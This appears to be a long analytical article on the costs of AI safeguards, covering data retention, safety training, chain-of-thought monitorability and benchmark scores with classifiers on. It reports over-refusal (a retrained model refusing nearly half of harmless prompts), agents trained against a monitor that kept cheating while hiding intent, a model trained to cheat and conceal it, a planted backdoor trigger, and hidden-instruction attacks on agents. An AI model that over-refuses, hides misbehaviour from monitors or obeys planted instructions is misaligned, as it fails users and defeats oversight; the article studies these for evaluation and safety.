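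Some business customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which the AI company discarded their requests and answers after processing them, so nobody could review them later. Automated checks could still examine each request as it arrived, but they couldn't compare it with earlier ones. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Each request in such an attack may look harmless by itself.

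In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced that the company would keep all requests to these models and all their answers for 30 days, mainly to detect new or complex attacks and to find and reduce false positives. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, its staff can read a conversation only if the system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reports that flagged material can stay on file for up to two years.

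The rule changed little for ordinary users, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but it mattered to banks, hospitals, law firms and others that had negotiated zero retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode those agreements and that customers couldn't opt out. They could accept it or stay with older models, without the new capabilities. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. Even a customer willing to accept the rule might have to tell its clients that another company now held their data, and change its contracts with them. The price per token doesn't include this legal and administrative work.

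Anthropic's answer to these complaints is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026. The customer keeps the conversations in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search the conversations for patterns of misuse and send any alert to the customer's security team. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that, by default, customers do any human review themselves. Pogorelec notes that the alert, called a Safety Case, contains none of the conversation. An investigator must therefore presumably look up the stored exchanges. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the service is free, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud provider to store, read and move the data.

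The 30-day rule remains the default, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* also applies it to the newer Fable 5.2. While the new system is being introduced, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Classifiers still check these customers' requests as they arrive, but Anthropic gives up the stored record it said it needed to find slower attacks.

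In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar approach called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while keeping the promise of zero retention. OpenAI receives only a narrow signal about the type of activity, and customers can investigate alerts with their own systems. They must set up their own storage and meet other technical and operational conditions, according to OpenAI's documentation. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it.

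Moving the work to customers could increase its total cost. In the invented example, suppose Y's 508 daily flags come from 200 business customers, and each customer reviews its own. Each receives two or three flags a day and spends about 13 minutes on them, so the total is still 42 hours a day. But if every customer trains two people, so that one can cover for the other, 400 people have to learn work that six full-time reviewers could have done centrally. Most of them will very rarely see a harmful case, and they can't compare it with cases at other companies.

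Local reviewers may need less time for each case. A bank's security team can ask a colleague whether a suspicious test was authorised, which an outsider at Anthropic would struggle to find out. Its staff may also already be cleared to read legal or medical material that outsiders aren't allowed to see. The customer has strong reason to investigate properly when passwords are stolen or an agent exceeds its authority, but less reason when its own managers are responsible for the misuse.

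Anthropic's own accounts would show almost none of this work. A comparison that counted only the AI company's spending would omit the 42 hours once the customers took over the review.

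## Costs of safety training and of readable reasoning

Safety training may make a model worse at mathematics or programming, and the model may refuse harmless requests. It may also use more computing power because it writes extra text while considering whether a request is safe. The company has to repeat the training for each new model. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because, once the model is in use, safety training doesn't require a second model to run beside it or people to review flagged cases.

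### Lost capability in reasoning models

In 2022, OpenAI found losses in InstructGPT's test scores and partly repaired them, but not every later model had such losses. In work that Canale reviews, training on human feedback lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of several ways to repair the losses. The best was to merge models, for example by averaging their parameters from before and after training, but it still left a slight loss.

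Reasoning models write out their working (a "chain of thought") before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two safer versions of one such model, the 32-billion-parameter s1.1-32B, using 1,000 examples for each. One set, DirectRefusal, paired harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, taken from the SafeChain dataset, had long reasoning. The team tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

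| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal as well | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain instead | 56.31% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers, which shows why a company can't do safety training once and then keep improving the model. Safety training with DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it also removed more than the whole gain from reasoning training. It took about ten minutes on eight chips, so a company that counted only the cost of training would hardly notice the expense.

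Part of that loss may have occurred because the model learned to stop thinking early, since every DirectRefusal example contained the same brief reasoning. If so, its answers also became cheaper to generate, and making it think for longer might restore some of the score. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model reasons poorly or just stops too soon.

When Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its science score fell from 49.49% to 41.41%, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. This result fits poorly with their conclusion that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable, because the model got worse at science without becoming safer.

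### Training methods with smaller losses

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the DirectRefusal examples on models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but changed much less of each model. Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them. For a table of weights W with d rows and k columns, the new table is

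W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the size of the correction. The rank, r, limits how complicated the correction can be. With r = 1, a table of 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns needs 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.

LoRA may work because refusing harmful requests seems to depend on only a few directions in a model's internal activity, while ordinary training disturbs many more. At rank 1, the models became about as safe as with ordinary training and kept most of their reasoning ability. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little on programming and the 8-billion model a little on mathematics, while the 7-billion model improved. Ordinary training on the same examples caused clear losses, which means much of the loss came from the training method and not from safety itself. However, LoRA was not effective on a model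 trained to follow instructions instead of to reason.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats safety corrections as patches that a company can add to a model over time. Its experiments introduced 15 kinds of attack over three rounds of training. Patches make each round cheaper, but someone still has to collect the new attacks and test the patched model.

Neither a safety score nor a reasoning score reveals over-refusal. A model that sees only harmful questions and refusals in safety training gets no practice at telling a harmless question from a harmful one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, measured this cost as well. At each training step, their software calculates one change that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning:

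corrected change = s − [min(0, s·r) / (r·r)] × r,

where s is the safety change, r is the reasoning change, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If s is (3, −1) and r is (0, 1), the corrected change is (3, 0).

The average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell only from 65.50% to 64.82% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and rose from 73.35% to 73.84% for one with 14 billion. The smaller model's average includes a larger drop, from 39.76% to 33.73%, on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Small gains on three other tests made up for less than half of that drop.

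The retraining did more harm by increasing refusals than by reducing reasoning ability. On three sets of harmless prompts, the original 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 4.67% and the retrained one 47.67%. Adding harmless prompts to the training cut this to 22.33% but lowered the average safety score from 98.99% to 96.05%. The safety scores published with the 64.82% capability result match those of the version trained without harmless prompts, so the model that kept nearly all its reasoning ability seems to be the one that refused almost half of the harmless prompts. Such test prompts tend to look suspicious, so the refusal rate on everyday traffic would be much lower, but a company reading only the capability table would see almost no downside to the retraining.

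Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The training took 500 steps on 1,024 chips, compared with at most 160 steps on eight chips for the smaller models. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell from 86.63% to 85.29%. A company that replaces its main model every few months would have to pay for a run like this each time.

The 2025 survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming an unavoidable loss. The newer results support the second view for test scores, but they don't yet show that safety training has no drawbacks.

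### Comparing models at the same safety level

In Huang and colleagues' tests, safety training with DirectRefusal lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.91 points, more than four times the 7.09-point drop with SafeChain. But the DirectRefusal model gave harmful answers to 0.8% of questions, compared with 30.8% for the SafeChain model. The tests don't show how far the reasoning score would fall if SafeChain training continued until the model also reached 0.8%, or whether it could reach that rate at all.

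One solution is to save versions of the DirectRefusal model during training, find one that gives harmful answers about 30.8% of the time, and compare its reasoning score with SafeChain's 56.31%. Xue and Mirzasoleiman plotted safety against reasoning after every pass through the training examples, which makes such comparisons possible. Unequal safety levels may also explain some conflicts between papers. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off, but the shorter examples in Huang and colleagues' tests did more damage.

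Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* builds the safety level into the definition of cost. The "alignment burden" is the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a safety target. The target consists of a test and the highest failure rate allowed on it. Canale proposes three ways to measure the burden:

- the number of distinct failures that a fixed search finds and someone must correct;
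- the training data or computing power needed to reach the target;
- the capability lost by the time the model reaches it.

The last is the alignment tax at a fixed safety level. Canale's full protocol also limits needless refusals, so a model can't reach that level by refusing everything.

Canale then asks how the burden B grows with a model's size N, using the formula

B = a × N^α.

If α is 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times the effort. If the safety budget grows in proportion to model size, the effort needed takes up a shrinking share of that budget when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1.

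The first measurement comes from a reanalysis of public data on Pythia models that classify text. The target was to cut the attack success rate to 10% while losing at most two percentage points of accuracy. On a spam-detection task, α was 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times the computing power to reach the target. This was about 0.3% of the computing power used for the original training for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. The smaller models went through more rounds of training, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which may have exaggerated the computing power they needed and made the estimate of α too low.

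Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and measured how quickly the computing power needed to correct a behavior grew with model size (α). Correcting false answers took roughly the same computing power at every size (α = −0.05). For risky stated preferences, such as a wish for power, α was 0.48. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, it was 0.89, but this result was too uncertain to classify. These averages understate the growth among the larger models. For risky preferences, α rises to 0.71 if the fit starts at 3 billion parameters, and an exploratory estimate puts it near 1 at 72 billion.

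A fourth test used a planted fault that made the model write a hostile sentence in response to a trigger. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the fault at every model size, but when the trainer didn't, the fault survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The training needed to correct a known failure is therefore a poor guide to the work needed to make a model safe. Canale's burden leaves out the work of finding failures, and evaluation alone took 45% to 71% of the chip time for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

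Both studies measured effort and only set a limit on how much capability a successful run could lose. Neither reports how much capability two models lose at the same level of safety, which is the figure a company choosing between them would most want.

### Reasoning about safety before answering

Some safety training makes every later answer longer. Sun and colleagues train the model to begin its reasoning by judging whether the request is harmful, even when it is harmless. This avoids running a second model, but the main model has to write more. If the judgement takes 50 tokens and the rest of the response takes 500 (both numbers are invented), the judgement adds 10% to the text the model produces. Anthropic's newest external classifiers add about 1% to computing costs, so building a check into the model doesn't necessarily cost less.

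A company can also give an existing model more time to think. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tried this at OpenAI with the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them on the attacks. The models resisted a variety of attacks better, and in many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as reasoning increased. In some important exceptions, extra reasoning didn't help.

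Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning can also make smaller open models harder to attack if attackers can't see the reasoning, but consistently makes them easier to attack if attackers can. A company that relies on extra reasoning for safety may have to hide it from customers, some of whom would like to check it. Extra reasoning also doesn't replace safety training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that it helps most in models that are already robust, for example because they were trained against attacks.

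The main difficulty is that the company also pays for extra reasoning on harmless requests. In the invented service with a million requests a day, ten of them harmful, 500 more tokens per request adds up to 500 million tokens a day, or 50 million for each harmful request. Giving extra reasoning only to the 508 requests that check Y flags would take about 254,000 tokens a day, but the two harmful requests that Y misses would get none.

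### The monitorability tax

A monitor can also read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a programming task. OpenAI built 13 tests covering 24 environments. In almost all of them, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that had access to only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor.

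OpenAI trained a family of models, using up to about 100 times as much computing power for the initial training of some as for others. It ran each model at many levels of reasoning effort and compared models with equal scores on mathematics, science and programming. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power in total. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax".

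OpenAI also calls a loss of capability a tax, because the tax depends on what the small model is compared with. The small model needs more computing power than the large model at low effort to get the same score. But a company willing to use that much computing power could instead let the large model reason for longer. Compared with that option, the small model uses the same computing power and scores slightly lower, but is much easier to monitor.

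Counting tokens would greatly exaggerate how much computing power the small model needs. In an invented example, a model with 30 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens, and one with 10 billion needs 3,900 to get the same score. At two operations per parameter for each token, the large model needs 60 trillion operations and the small one 78 trillion. The small model writes almost four times as much text but uses only 30% more computing power. The user may still wait longer, and OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

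A cheaper option is to ask for more reasoning only when something looks wrong, so that the company pays for the extra tokens only in the cases it inspects. OpenAI tried asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". Monitors did better when they could read the reasoning behind the replies, especially if the model had reasoned only briefly before its original answer.

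An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, used "monitorability tax" for the improvement a company gives up by not training agents strongly against a monitor that reads their reasoning. A little training against the monitor produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With too much, the agents kept cheating but hid their intentions.

In April 2026 OpenAI released test data and code for measuring monitorability, and said it would report results for future leading reasoning models for as long as such monitoring remained an important part of its safety strategy. Astra's results were worse than those of earlier models, according to OpenAI's system card, which the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes. Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of its misbehaviour. If that trend continues, a company could pay for as many reasoning tokens as before and get less protection from them.

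Longer reasoning can have different effects in training than in use. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training models to reason improved their monitorability as a by-product. Letting the models work with longer texts during that training could reduce the improvement, even when it raised their scores.

Companies also have a financial reason to shorten reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects readability by training the open model GPT-OSS-120B to use fewer tokens. Another model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. On graduate-level science questions, the combined rating fell from 3.794 to 3.480.

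They then tried to restore the lost information without giving back all the savings. For each prompt, the model wrote several attempts, and the training rewarded reasoning that made its own answer easier to predict:

reward = [log P(answer, given its own reasoning) − log (average P(answer, given each attempt's reasoning))] / length of answer.

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but averages 0.4 across all the attempts, the reasoning earns a reward. If both are 0.8, it earns nothing, because the other attempts' reasoning predicts the answer just as well. On the science questions, this reward recovered 56.3% of the lost rating and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the rating and kept 72.5% of the savings.

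Anwar and colleagues also tested whether a monitor caught more cheating, using a smaller model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. When they rewarded longer reasoning instead, the monitor caught just 3.9% of the cheating, although the reasoning was about as long as after the new training. Extra tokens therefore help a monitor only if they contain information about what the model is doing, so a company can't judge how readable its model's reasoning is by its length.

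### A comparison at equal compute

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models are the same size, so the number of tokens each writes is a fair measure of the computing power it uses. The safer model writes 30% more tokens because it checks each request and explains its work more fully.

| | Tokens per answer | Benchmark score | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1,000 | 70% | 20% |
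| Safer model | 1,300 | 70% | 5% |
| Ordinary model, allowed to think for longer | 1,300 | 73% | 16% |

At equal compute, the safer model scores three points lower than the ordinary model and prevents 11 more attacks in every 100. The first two rows show no loss of capability and a difference of 15 attacks because the safer model used more compute. When the ordinary model also uses 1,300 tokens, it scores three points higher and resists more attacks, as would be expected from OpenAI's tests of longer reasoning.

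If the company would never have paid for longer answers from the ordinary model, the first two rows are the right comparison, and the safer model uses 30% more tokens with no loss of score. If the company would have paid for them, the safer model scores three points lower and uses no extra tokens. Counting both the extra tokens and the lower score against the safer model would count the same tokens twice.

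The three-point loss applies only to work that benefits from longer thinking. On simple questions, the ordinary model might score 95% with either short or long reasoning. The safer model's extra tokens would then add expense and delay but not reduce capability, and the company could avoid most of them by requesting the longer reasoning only for difficult or suspicious requests.

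## Benchmark scores with safeguards switched on: Claude Fable and Mythos

Safer and less safe models usually differ in their training as well as their safeguards, so it's hard to tell how much of a gap in scores comes from the safeguards. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos can be compared unusually directly because they are the same model, but Mythos has looser biology and cybersecurity safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic describes the September 2026 versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as having identical weights. If the two score differently on the same test run in the same way, the cause must be the safeguards or chance.

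Mythos still has some safeguards. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 ran with every safety classifier on except those for cybersecurity. A gap between Fable's and Mythos's scores therefore measures the effect of Fable's stricter safeguards, not of all safeguards.

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own software to the model, refused flagged requests by default, though developers could turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, notes that most evaluators used the API, so whether they turned on the fallback could change the score.

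Evaluators who used Claude Code had to search its logs to find out which model had answered, because it recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry and not in the answer. In the 120-question test described earlier, Claude Code returned error messages instead of fallback answers, so its behaviour may have varied with its version or settings.

### How to calculate delivered performance

Delivered performance is what users get from a model with its safeguards on, including refusals and fallbacks. On a benchmark it is

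delivered performance = (1 − share flagged) × own score + share flagged × fallback score.

The own score is the model's score on the tasks it answers itself. The fallback score is the weaker model's score on the flagged tasks, or zero if the system refuses them.

In an invented example, the main model scores 80% on the tasks it answers and the fallback model scores 70% on the rest.

| Share flagged | Delivered score with refusals | Delivered score with fallback |
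|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| 40% | 48.0% | 76.0% |
| 90% | 8.0% | 71.0% |

To work out how much performance the safeguards take away, an evaluator also needs to know how well the main model would have done on the flagged tasks. The loss is

share flagged × (main model's score on flagged tasks − fallback score).

If the main model would also have scored 80% on the flagged tasks, flagging 40% of all tasks lowers the score by 4 points when a fallback model answers them and by 32 points when they are refused. Outsiders usually can't measure this loss, because they can't run the main model on tasks that its safeguards block. Anthropic can measure it by giving the same tasks to Mythos.

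The formula suits exam questions better than long tasks, where an agent may hand over one step and do the rest itself. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy without seeing the original code. In tests that mostly used several agents at once, a fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of runs, but fewer than 1% of turns overall. Entering 72% as the share flagged would count the weaker fallback model as doing nearly three quarters of the work.

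The effect of counting a refusal as zero also depends on the test. An ordinary exam gives zero for both a refusal and a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives zero for an unanswered question. On that test, refusing every flagged question scores higher than having a fallback model answer them all and get more than half wrong.

### Independent tests of Fable 5

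Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. The model ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests, with a score of 64.9. The system used the fallback on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions as the fallback. Opus 4.8 alone scored roughly 46%. If the fallback questions were about as hard as the others, Opus 4.8's answers to them contributed about four points (0.09 × 46). Counting those questions as refusals would have reduced Fable 5's score to about 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 would have scored just under 54%. By this estimate, the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score by less than one point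 with the fallback and would have lowered it by nearly five without it.

The score doesn't include the price of the fallback. The Decoder notes that customers still pay for rerouted requests. Running Humanity's Last Exam on Fable 5 cost about $2,200 with fallback included, the most Artificial Analysis had recorded for any model.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* summarises scores that Vals AI, another evaluator, published under both rules. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the Vals Index, a combined measure of economically useful work, when refused requests were retried on Opus 4.8, and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the same change cut Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved it from second place to 94th.

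The two GPQA scores let us estimate how many questions the safeguards blocked. If both come from the same run, the 37.62-point difference consists of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 refused them, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It answered 55.56% of all the questions correctly by itself, so it refused at most 44.4%. It was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it answered. Its 94th-place ranking reflects how often the system refused science questions, so it is a poor guide to how much science the model knows.

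On the Vals Index, the two scores differ by only 0.22 points. The safeguards may have flagged somewhat more than 0.22% of the work, since flagged tasks that Opus 4.8 failed score zero under either rule. But even if Opus 4.8 solved only one flagged task in five, the share flagged would be just over 1%. Most of the index evidently had little to do with the subjects that Fable 5's classifiers cover, whereas Vals AI saw the model refuse nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

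Some evaluators held back material because of Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its reasoning puzzles private so that developers can't train on them, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under that rule. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. In June, customers therefore had no verified ARC score for Fable 5, which was already on sale. By September, the foundation had verified scores for Fable 5.1 of 97.5% on the first version of its puzzles and 90% on the second.

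### The refusal rate on Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam gives agents long tasks whose results a program can check. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, often switching to Opus 4.8 partway through after classifying a science question as "cybersecurity or biology". The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed by itself, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall.

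These figures don't fit together. With 35% of tasks diverted, the total should be

0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%.

To get 22.0%, the diverted share has to be

(22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) = 15.4%.

Rounding in the published scores could move that share to between about 14% and 17%, still far from 35%. The refusal rate may come from a different run, may include refusals on tasks that the evaluators later left out of the scores, or may be a mistake. The 35% figure shouldn't be used with these scores to calculate delivered performance.

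Much of Fable 5's drop from 22.8% to 17.6% probably came from the switch to a weaker model, since the diverted tasks were no harder than the others for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of all the tasks and, as the article appears to report, 23.8% of the ones that Fable 5 completed by itself. It must therefore have passed roughly 25% of the diverted tasks if they made up about 15% of the total, or about 24% if they made up 35%.

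Even so, the switch didn't determine which model came first. GPT-5.5 led by one point on the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and by two points overall.

### Anthropic's scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

In September, Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 science and engineering tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

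| Model | Score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 660 |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 990 |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 990 |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 990 |

Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score, which puts the gap between almost zero and 10 points. That range is probably too wide, since both versions attempted the same 66 tasks and some of the variation between runs comes from differences between tasks. The gap was smaller for the previous pair, in which Mythos 5 scored 45%.

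The system card's discussion of Terminal-Bench does not explain the gap. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes a footnote from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) that attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". "Earlier" may mean that Anthropic ran the test before it finished updating Fable 5.1's safeguards. If so, the safeguards that customers received may have lowered the score by less than 5.1 points.

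The loss formula implies that the safeguards flagged at least 5.1% of Fable 5.1's runs, or about 50 of the 990. The share was that low only if Mythos 5.1 would have passed every flagged run and the fallback failed them all. If the fallback did only 25 points worse than Mythos 5.1 on flagged runs, the share was about 20%.

paddo argues that these were all false positives because the benchmark contains no cybersecurity work. Anthropic's description mentions computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster. But it offers these only as examples, so the benchmark may include a few tasks closer to security. Anthropic's own description of the safeguards as "less precise" does suggest that many of the interventions were mistakes.

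Terminal-Bench is the only test in the card's summary table with a separate score for Mythos 5.1. For the other tests, readers have to check the notes to find out which version Anthropic used, whether its safeguards were on, and how an intervention affected the score.

The scoring rule also varies from test to test. On OSWorld 2.0, where an agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored zero on any task in which the safeguards intervened. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 also scored zero when they intervened, but a fallback model could finish the task for Fable 5.1. The AutomationBench score rose from 17.05% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1, and some of that increase may come from the rule change rather than a better model.

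On Toolathlon, which tests agents on office and online tasks, Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on against other models with theirs off. Fable 5.1 passed 77.8% of 324 attempts and Opus 5 passed 80.6%, a difference of about nine attempts. The safeguards affected 15 of Fable 5.1's attempts. A fallback model did some or all of the work in 11, and the classifiers ended the other four, which counted as failures. The safeguards could account for the whole difference, but only if at least nine of those 15 attempts failed and Fable 5.1 would have passed them with the safeguards off.

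On OfficeQA, by contrast, Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on scored higher (80.2%) than the older Mythos 5 without safeguards (79.0%). OfficeQA questions require calculations from old US Treasury documents, so the classifiers presumably had little to flag.

A fallback can also change how safe the delivered system is. Anthropic audited Fable 5.1's behaviour with the fallbacks on and found that it did slightly worse on several measures, because the fallback models were less well aligned. paddo reports that in one test of whether hidden instructions could hijack agents, 64% of requests went to a fallback. Every successful attack involved a fallback model, and none involved the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave itself. Sending dangerous requests to weaker models may still reduce the worst harms, because those models can't help a malicious user as much. But a company that tests only its main model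 will miss the mistakes its fallback makes.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November versions in the same way, as one underlying model with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls both versions "Mythos" by default and mentions Fable only where the difference matters. This is convenient for discussing the model's capabilities, but a customer reading a benchmark table needs to know which version each score is for.

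### Choosing a scoring rule

A score without safeguards measures the underlying model. Safety researchers can use it to judge how dangerous the model could be, and vetted customers can use it to estimate how Mythos will perform, but nobody else can use the model it measures. The score also makes generations easier to compare, because changes to the classifiers don't affect it.

A score measured with safeguards on is closer to what the public gets, but it can change without any change to the model. Anthropic's August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If it cut all flags on GPQA Diamond by the same proportion, the share of questions flagged would fall from about 40% to 6%, and Fable 5's score with refusals counted as failures would rise from 55.56% to about 87%. The real change could be smaller, because the test also covers chemistry and physics.

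A published score can also change for reasons unrelated to the classifiers, such as a revision of the index. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Fable 5 a score of 60 on a later version of the Artificial Analysis index, which combined nine tests instead of ten, so that score isn't comparable with the 64.9 from June. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5 at 62, but Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had also risen by two points, so the index had probably changed again.

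Fable 5's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose too, from 53% in June to 55.5% in the September comparison. Looser biology safeguards may explain a small part of the increase, but by the earlier estimate, removing every fallback would have added less than one point. Most of the increase probably had another cause, such as a change in how Artificial Analysis ran or marked the test.

Artificial Analysis reported fallback on about 8% of tasks for Fable 5 and about 4% of output tokens for Fable 5.1. Because one figure counts tasks and the other counts tokens, we can't conclude that the fallback rate halved. If the flagged answers were shorter than average, for example, 4% of tokens could represent well over 4% of tasks.

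Evaluators could also leave out the flagged tasks and score Fable only on those it answered itself. This avoids giving Fable credit for Opus's answers, but it removes many of the biology and security questions and may make the test easier or harder. The comparison is fair only if evaluators score the other models on the same tasks, as Agents' Last Exam did.

For a company choosing a product, delivered performance is the better main figure, provided it is measured with the fallback setting the company would use. A developer who leaves the API on its default setting should look at the score with refusals counted as failures. Evaluators should also give the test date, the share of tasks flagged, the model's score on the tasks it answered itself, and the fallback's score on the rest. Readers can then calculate the result under either rule and see which figures need updating when Anthropic changes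 its classifiers.

The company should use its own flagged share instead of the benchmark's, because benchmark topics differ from ordinary traffic. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, which uses realistic tasks from many occupations, compared with 9% on Humanity's Last Exam. An accountancy firm might see less than 2%, while the safeguards might have diverted most of a virology laboratory's requests in June. Either could estimate its share by running a few hundred past requests through Fable and counting how many the safeguards flag. It would then need to score the answers to those flagged requests separately, since the fallback may do much better or worse on them than its average benchmark score suggests.

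## Adding the costs into one comparison

In the invented example, X catches nine harmful exchanges a day and Y catches eight, but X uses more computing power, blocks more harmless requests and makes more work for reviewers. To decide whether catching the ninth exchange is worth these extra costs, the company needs to express them in one unit. Money is the obvious choice because computing power and reviewers' time already have prices.

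### The full-cost formula

A safeguard's full daily cost is the sum of seven terms:

computing + delay + false positives + review + lost capability + building and updating + harm from misses.

| Term | Daily amount | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Exchanges × added computing cost of each | All traffic |
| Delay | Exchanges × value lost by waiting | All traffic |
| False positives | Harmless exchanges × false positive rate × loss per wrong flag | Harmless traffic |
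| Review | Flagged exchanges × hours per case × hourly pay | Flagged traffic |
| Lost capability | Answered exchanges × value lost through worse answers | Answered traffic |
| Building and updating | Cost of each version ÷ days in use | New models and new kinds of harm |
| Harm from misses | Harmful exchanges × (1 − recall) × harm from each | Harmful traffic |

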